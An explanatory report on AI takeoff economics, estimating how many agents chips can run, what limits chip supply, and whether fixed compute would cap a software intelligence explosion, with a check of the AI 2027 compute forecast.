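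A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up half a terabyte, which leaves room for about 2,200 agents. But to write one more token for every agent, the chips have to read the parameters and all the stored histories again. Epoch AI gives the rack's maximum reading speed as 576 terabytes per second, and found that real systems achieved about 30 percent of the maximum. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, the number of agents is:

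576 × 0.3 / 35 = 4.9 terabytes read per token

(4.9 − 0.5) / 0.0092 = about 480 agents

This is about seven agents per chip. Speculative decoding could as much as triple this number. If the processors did arithmetic twice as fast but read memory at the same speed, the rack couldn't run more agents.

The same calculation gives a rough world total. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in all the AI chips in its sales data can be read at a combined 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. At 480 agents for every 576 terabytes per second, those chips could run about 60 million agents with Kimi K2.6, before any gain from speculative decoding. The combined speed has grown by 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, so two more years at that rate would allow about a billion agents. The total would be lower with larger models and higher with shorter histories.

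AI agents also don't need to sleep, so 33 million running around the clock would log as many hours in a year as about 145 million people working 2,000 hours each. Li and Bye expect agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do now, though delays in building data centers could keep some chips idle.

### What holds back the supply of chips

Advanced packaging is the step that combines one or more processor dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base to make an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor dies. Factories could in principle make eight times as many AI processor dies if they stopped making phone chips and other products, but nobody could turn the extra dies into working AI chips without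 more HBM and packaging.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most AI chips, increased its packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory was still scarce in 2026. Only three companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that the shortage had raised the prices of laptops and game consoles. It also reports that the chairman of SK Group, the parent company of SK Hynix, one of the three, expected demand to exceed supply by about 20 percent through 2030. New chips will also each use more memory. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* says Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will have one terabyte, compared with 288 gigabytes in a GB300. Each chip could then hold more agents' histories, but the same supply of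 memory would be enough for fewer chips.

Even when the factory already exists, a chip takes roughly four to seven months to go from blank silicon to running AI models. Processor dies go into production about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before. Installation in a data center then takes a few weeks to about three months. Building a new chip factory takes years.

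The chips also need electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that this much hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Ten times as much hardware of the same efficiency would need over 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers are approaching one gigawatt each, so this would take about a hundred data centers that size. New power plants and transmission lines usually take years to build, though with more efficient chips, fewer of them would be needed.

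Money could become a limit soon too. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The largest AI developers have been roughly quadrupling their computing power every year, partly by renting a growing share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, they can keep up that pace only if total spending more than doubles every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Steady spending would still add chips every year, but more slowly.

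Despite these limits, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This growth is very fast for heavy industry but slow compared with a fast takeoff. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 10 percent in a month and 73 percent in six months.

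Li found that the capacity to run agents has grown faster than compute, but some of that gain came from a single change in chip design. According to Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, the best chip of the previous generation. The Russian report says Epoch AI expects only about a 2.2-fold gain from the next generation. It also says that when Epoch AI tested the model on Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at about half the predicted speed.

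### Which delays could AI shorten?

An AI that was good at research might remove some of these limits. Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make the chips. All the figures are rough:

| Feedback loop | Work the AI takes over | Main delay | Room to increase effective compute |
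|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new factories | A hundred thousandfold, using energy available on Earth |

Software has the shortest delay. Developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which takes much less time than training a new one. Forethought expects AI to take over software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can generate all the data they need to automate it.

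AI could make chip design much faster, but a new design improves only the chips made after it. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's chips provide about a fifth of all the computing power sold by the end of that quarter. If AI designers doubled the performance of every new chip without slowing production, the first chips would ship at least 16 weeks later. After another quarter of shipments, the world's total computing power would be about a fifth larger than it would have been with the old design.

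The production loop has the longest delay, but Forethought thinks it is the most likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would then make each doubling faster than the last, unless raw materials ran short. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought gives this loop an 80 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, and the chip-design loop 65 percent. These odds don't cover how soon the acceleration would start, and the first round of the production loop still has to wait for a factory to be built.

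AI could shorten the delays that come mainly from planning and coordination. For example, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025, without superhuman AI. Other delays are physical. A wafer goes through hundreds of processing steps, each of which depends on the one before, so even a more intelligent AI couldn't run them all at once. AI might invent a faster process, but engineers would then have to build and test the equipment for it.

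Forethought finds it plausible that an AI takeoff could start fast, with software improving about a thousandfold, and then slow down, with further gains coming over years from better and more plentiful chips.

### The falling price of the same ability

Software improvements let existing chips do more. In a September 2026 Epoch AI report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it had fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the prices of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing had ever fallen.

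*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a slower decline in price, of 5 to 10 times a year, for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributed the decline to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. Hardware probably explains only a small part. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so if prices fall 13-fold in a year, about a tenfold fall must come from something else. Some of that could come from companies cutting their profit margins, but lower margins don't let a chip run more agents.

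At Epoch AI's rate, the price of the steel buyer's 20,000 rollouts would fall from $400 to about $31 in a year, and to under $3 in two years. This would help only if the seller kept using the same negotiator. If both companies moved to newer models that used as much computing as the old ones, the price of the rollouts would fall much less. The modelling overhead wouldn't fall at all, since it depends on how much computing the negotiator uses compared with the buyer.

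The most capable models haven't become cheaper to use in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from models that cost more to run. If the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 13 each year, the same budget buys about 24 percent more of it each month, while the world's stock of AI chips grows by about 10 percent a month.

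## Whether a fixed stock of compute stops a software takeoff

AI software has been getting more efficient faster than the world has been adding chips. If AI systems did the research behind those gains, they might speed up their own progress without waiting for new chip factories. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Economists' estimates of how much a fixed stock of compute would slow such a takeoff depend heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

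### How better software pays for more researchers

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human one. The researchers discover how to run the same model with half the arithmetic, so the same chips can now run 20,000. The next improvement takes more work to find because the easiest ideas are gone. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

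Economists describe this balance with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 1.2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for each doubling of efficiency. The workforce doubles in the meantime, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last one (1.78/2). If r is 0.8, total research has to grow 2.38-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long.

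If r stayed at 1.2, an endless series of doublings would take about nine times as long as the first doubling. Software can't improve endlessly on fixed hardware, so r has to fall at some point. How much an explosion could achieve depends on how far the software improves before then.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months. Since late 2021, the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a halving time of six months for both. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which puts r above 1.

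Later estimates mostly agree. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the published estimates listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also include 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean that progress slows down.

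These estimates cover years when AI researchers had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

### Experiments and the ceiling on speed

AI researchers have to test most of their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs for its products and the other 90 percent on experiments and other training. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas.

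In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson puts this objection in terms of a standard formula from economics. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the compute for experiments, each measured as a multiple of today's level. If both inputs have equal weight, the pace of software progress is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, like trucks and drivers. A delivery company with a fixed number of trucks can hire more drivers to run them day and night, but any drivers beyond that add nothing.

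To find the fastest possible pace with today's compute, set K to 1 and let L grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. That leaves:

Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|)

The table gives this ceiling for several values of ρ, along with the pace the formula predicts for large but finite amounts of labour. All the figures are multiples of today's pace.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
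|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

A small change in σ makes an enormous difference to the ceiling but a much smaller difference to progress early on. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is about three times as fast at ρ = 0, where it has no ceiling, as at ρ = −0.2, where it can't exceed 32 times its initial rate.

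The ceiling also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes in its central case that each doubling of software quality makes further progress about 16 percent slower for the same research effort, so four doublings halve the pace. If ρ is −0.4, even unlimited labour can produce only about ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, before progress slows to today's speed. If ρ is −0.2, it can produce about twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement.

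### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's replies

Epoch AI argued that an explosion driven by software alone would end early if experiments and research labour are complements. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where complements are common. A 2014 study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought this would end the explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

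Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, and reconstructed the argument using the ceiling of about 6. He reports that published estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

He gives several reasons to doubt that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. These doubts weaken Epoch AI's argument, but compute could turn out to be either a looser or a tighter bottleneck than the formula predicts.

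Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. One explanation is that companies eventually reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could do this in days or weeks instead of decades, so he takes values of ρ close to zero as seriously as the published estimates. He also mentions an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AIs do an experiment's arithmetic by thinking it through, so they need no experimental compute. But an AI's thinking also runs on chips, and doing arithmetic by reasoning in words takes far more computation than doing it directly. With a fixed stock of chips, this would make the shortage worse.

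Davidson's point about the quality of researchers is stronger. Factory data show the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one, instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and they only cover differences between people, while AI could be much more capable than any person.

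He also argues that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the company's largest models matter. Efficiency gains don't allow more of these experiments, because the largest models grow more capable at the same rate.

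Davidson replies that if experiments close to the size of the largest training runs were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet he saw no sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a constant number of full-size experiments. It doesn't show that they could manage without any growth in compute, because the experiments they did run kept getting larger.

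Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, he thinks they could speed up software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. That would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things abundant labour could do, such as optimising every part of the software. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

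Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite the limits on compute, at 10 to 40 percent. He defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute, or nearly 17 doublings, in under a year with no additional hardware. Eth and Davidson put the current rate at one doubling every six months, so progress would have to average about eight times today's pace for the whole year. A ceiling of 6 on the speed-up would rule that out. Davidson wasn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagreed about the likely outcome.

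### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, their wages, the compute used for research, and the price of renting AI chips.

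Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per employee. The change is large if compute can easily replace labour and small if it can't. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula for research output implies:

ln(compute / labour) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

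Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, doubling wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use six times as much compute per employee. The two inputs would then be easy to substitute for each other, and a fixed stock of compute would not cap progress.

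They then tried measuring what experiments need by how many a company could run at the size of its largest models, instead of by compute. This number is the company's research compute divided by its training compute. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest model takes a thousand times as much compute to train, an experiment at full size costs a hundred times as much as before.

Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies didn't replace them with labour. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so Whitfill and Wu read the result as roughly zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers can't speed up research beyond today's pace without extra experiments.

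The conditions for a software intelligence explosion depend on which estimate is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion can happen as long as returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if each proportional improvement in algorithms gets easier to find as algorithms improve. Under that condition, a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu found fairly implausible.

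The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments is therefore constant in their data by assumption, and they warned that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's compute for experiments that year was nine times its compute for final training runs, although the two sources may classify training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

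Chan and colleagues also consider the question open. Small experiments might reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and may get better at this.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

According to Tadepalli, Gundlach, who led the price study described earlier, also investigated with colleagues where past gains in training efficiency came from. They retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the savings to the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model account for a factor of 2,700 of that gain, and all other changes account for a factor of about 2.6.

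An algorithmic change whose benefit depends on scale might save almost nothing in a small model and nine-tenths of the compute in a large one. If most useful discoveries are like this, small experiments can easily miss them, which undermines Davidson's hope that companies could extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Past progress in algorithms would also partly reflect the growth of training runs. With fixed hardware, a company would keep the savings it had found at its current scale, but it couldn't make old ideas more valuable by training larger models.

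The returns to research vary a great deal with the measure of efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The table combines that growth rate with several estimates of annual efficiency gains:

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
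| Training image-recognition systems, later estimate | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training image-recognition systems, OpenAI's estimate for 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.60 |
| Running open language models, at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |
| All AI software together, two estimates | 3.5-fold and 10-fold | 1.5 and 2.7 |

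These values of r are rough, because most of the efficiency data come from years when staff numbers probably grew more slowly, which would make the true r higher for the older measurements. Even so, the projection can change from clear acceleration to near standstill depending on which measure is used.

### Doing tasks more cheaply, and doing more of them

Tadepalli argues that a single number for AI progress hides two requirements. AI has to become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks. Fast progress on one doesn't make up for slow progress on the other.

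Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and becomes so efficient that those tasks use no resources. The human researchers can then all work on the other half, but their output still limits total research. In Tadepalli's model, with a σ between tasks of 0.61, research capacity is at most about six times what the humans could do alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

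If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the chips supply the same amount of labour, spread over more tasks. A company with 1,000 human researchers, and chips that can do the work of another 1,000, can then do at most the work of 2,000.

Each requirement has its own returns to research, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, both as continuously compounded annual rates:

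0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold annual gain in running open models, and the 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.09-fold estimates in the table share the rest equally.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before.

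This gives capability returns of 3.45. The estimate of how work is spread across long tasks comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. But capability could be growing much more slowly than Tadepalli estimates and still meet the condition.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence:

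| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy historical data. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were lower in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, more than learning all the other inputs together.

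The model leaves out compute for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for a test. Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about this constraint, so the 49 percent figure can't settle their dispute. The model could also underestimate progress, because it represents AI with better research judgment than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli's paper also shows how much experiments could matter. If compute for experiments is counted as a research input that makes up two-thirds of spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, total research effort grows at 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the returns to it fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

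Fixing the stock of compute makes the condition stricter, because only the labour input can then grow. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, doubling labour raises research effort by just 26 percent if labour has a third of the weight, so the returns would have to exceed 3 to produce an explosion. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that growth in experimental compute contributed to past progress in proportion to its cost. Davidson thinks it contributed less, since the models that researchers needed to test were also growing.

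### How large and how long?

Forethought models what would happen after AI fully automates AI research. It assumes a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour rises 900-fold while compute for experiments stays the same.

Davidson and Houlden guess that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on r. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it in several steps:

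| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't develop methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed hardware together cut r by more than half. Without the earlier increases for capability and later improvements, they would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. The increase for capability relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so the median of 1.2 depends on some very uncertain judgments.

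Software also has a limit in this model, and r falls towards zero as software approaches it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become from a million to ten million billion times as efficient before reaching that limit. They compare AI training with human learning, then guess how far better data and learning methods could improve on the brain.

With inputs drawn at random from their ranges, the model gives these results:

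| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures refer to total AI progress, about half of which has come from growing compute. Achieving three years of total progress through software alone would therefore take six years' worth of software improvement. Davidson and Houlden think an average of 30 times the recent pace over a whole year is out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

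These results assume that σ is exactly 1. The adjustments to r make progress harder when compute is fixed, but they never impose a ceiling. If ρ is −0.4, the upper half of the range for the initial speed-up is impossible, because all of it is above the ceiling of about 6. The results are best read as what could happen if Davidson is mostly right about experiments.

Training runs are another possible bottleneck, since Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. If software progress became ten times as fast, researchers would make as many discoveries during a three-month run as they now make in two and a half years. The new model would include none of the discoveries that had to be in place when training began.

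A company that makes training ten times as efficient could train the same model in nine days instead of ninety, but it couldn't also use that gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. If training becomes a thousand times as efficient and the company uses a factor of ten to save time, a factor of a hundred is left for making the model more capable.

Companies can also fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. Forethought tested a version of its takeoff model in which a company has to retrain each generation of AI from scratch and shorten the training runs as progress accelerates. Forethought still found that three years of progress in one year was likely and that ten was unlikely. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either workaround could go.

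### Does the loop sustain itself now?

AI already helps with AI research, so in principle researchers can measure the feedback loop before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of its three links: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI capability, and how much greater capability adds to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if compute and human staff don't grow.

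The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, which makes the first link about 1. The second link is about 6.5, meaning tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

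Cunningham and colleagues use companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers to estimate that each point has added about 9 percent to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points make research a little less than twice as productive, but it would have to become three times as productive to sustain the same pace. On this estimate, the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs.

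The 9 percent figure is rough, and it has been rising. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic later reported about a fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model. These are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains hard to interpret. Writing code faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor if researchers then have to wait for chips to run it.

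A loop that passed the threshold could also fall back below it. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect short-lived growth spurts like this because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others. It may also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at tasks that need scarce data from the outside world.

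A more reliable estimate would require figures that the companies don't publish. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it didn't say how large the share was. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest testing directly whether compute limits progress, by having a company randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others. That would be expensive, so they propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

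## Applying the costs to a published takeoff scenario

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the accompanying compute forecast, the leading company ends 2027 with about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on only 6 percent of its compute. The forecast sets aside no compute for predicting other agents, so we can use it to see what adding that overhead would change.

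### Where the million copies come from

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts with the world's supply of AI chips. Dean expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The world's stock would grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He assigns the leading company 15 to 20 percent of the total, and 6 percent of that share is about a million H100 equivalents.

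Dean kept the share at 6 percent to leave compute for experiments. He expected experiments to take up 35 percent by late 2027, up from 4 percent in 2024.

He also assumed that the company would have its own chips for running models by then. Each would do as much arithmetic as 100 H100s but read its memory as fast as 200 H100s, at 720 terabytes per second. The company would use 10,000 of its own chips for its AI researchers.

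Dean expected the largest training runs in early 2027 to use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, and estimated that the resulting model would have ten trillion parameters. At half a byte each, these take up five terabytes. Each copy also needs about 25 gigabytes for its stored history, which Dean assumed would average 20,000 tokens. The chips have to read all this again for every new token, so the company can run many slow copies or a few fast ones:

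| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per set of parameters, 440 copies sharing it | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Ten chips per set of parameters, ten copies sharing it | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Each fast copy is 30 times as fast, but together they write only a fifteenth as much. The chips read the same five terabytes of parameters to produce ten tokens instead of 440. Dean assumed that the company would settle somewhere between these extremes.

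He also expected the most intelligent model to shrink to two trillion parameters by late 2027, because AI researchers would have found many ways to make it more efficient. In the scenario, these researchers speed up AI progress 50-fold in the third quarter and 2,000-fold in the fourth. The million copies are therefore partly a result of the takeoff, and Dean warned that this part of his forecast depends on it.

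Dean's average for the last quarter, 600,000 copies writing 430 tokens per second each, is lower than the headline figure of a million copies at 50 times human speed. Dean takes that speed to be 500 words per second, so the million copies would write about 2.6 times as much in total. The 10,000 chips could supply that only if they read less than 11 gigabytes for each token. This looks feasible, since Kimi K2.6 needs only about 9.2 gigabytes per token for a history 13 times as long as the one Dean assumes. But his calculation uses the chips' maximum reading speed, and Epoch AI found that real systems achieved about 30 percent of the maximum. At that rate, the chips could run only about 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed.

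### Checking the forecast against real chips

Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million sold by then were running. In Dean's forecast, the leading company has 9 percent of the world total around that time, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, puts OpenAI at 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million.

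The OpenAI figure is based on the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that an H100 in a data center uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 uses about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore power 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing came to 1.64 million, though Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) cautions that all these models involve some guesswork.

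To match the forecast, OpenAI would need about 9 to 11 times as much compute by the end of 2027. Its compute grew about 17-fold in the previous two years. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Twelve gigawatts of GB200s would be equivalent to about 14.5 million H100s, and newer chips should provide more compute per gigawatt.

The special chips aren't essential either. About 900,000 GB300s could read memory as fast as Dean's 10,000 chips. They would use about 13 percent of the company's compute, compared with 6 percent for the special chips, because GB300s read memory more slowly for the same amount of arithmetic.

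The forecast has been less accurate about how companies use their chips. Dean expected the leading company to use 30 percent of its compute to serve customers in 2025, falling to 13 percent in late 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. To reach Dean's figure, a company would have to hold back products while still raising money for chips.

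### Is the scenario on schedule?

Having enough chips doesn't show that AI will improve as quickly as the scenario says. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own predictions for 2025 with what had happened and put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

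*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, was much less cautious than *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which had reported almost unchanged forecasts less than three months earlier. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The November update calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later. It forecast that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 would bring a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

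The new estimate doesn't contradict the 65 percent grade, which covers many predictions about 2025. The estimate covers one measure at one company a year later, and it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold.

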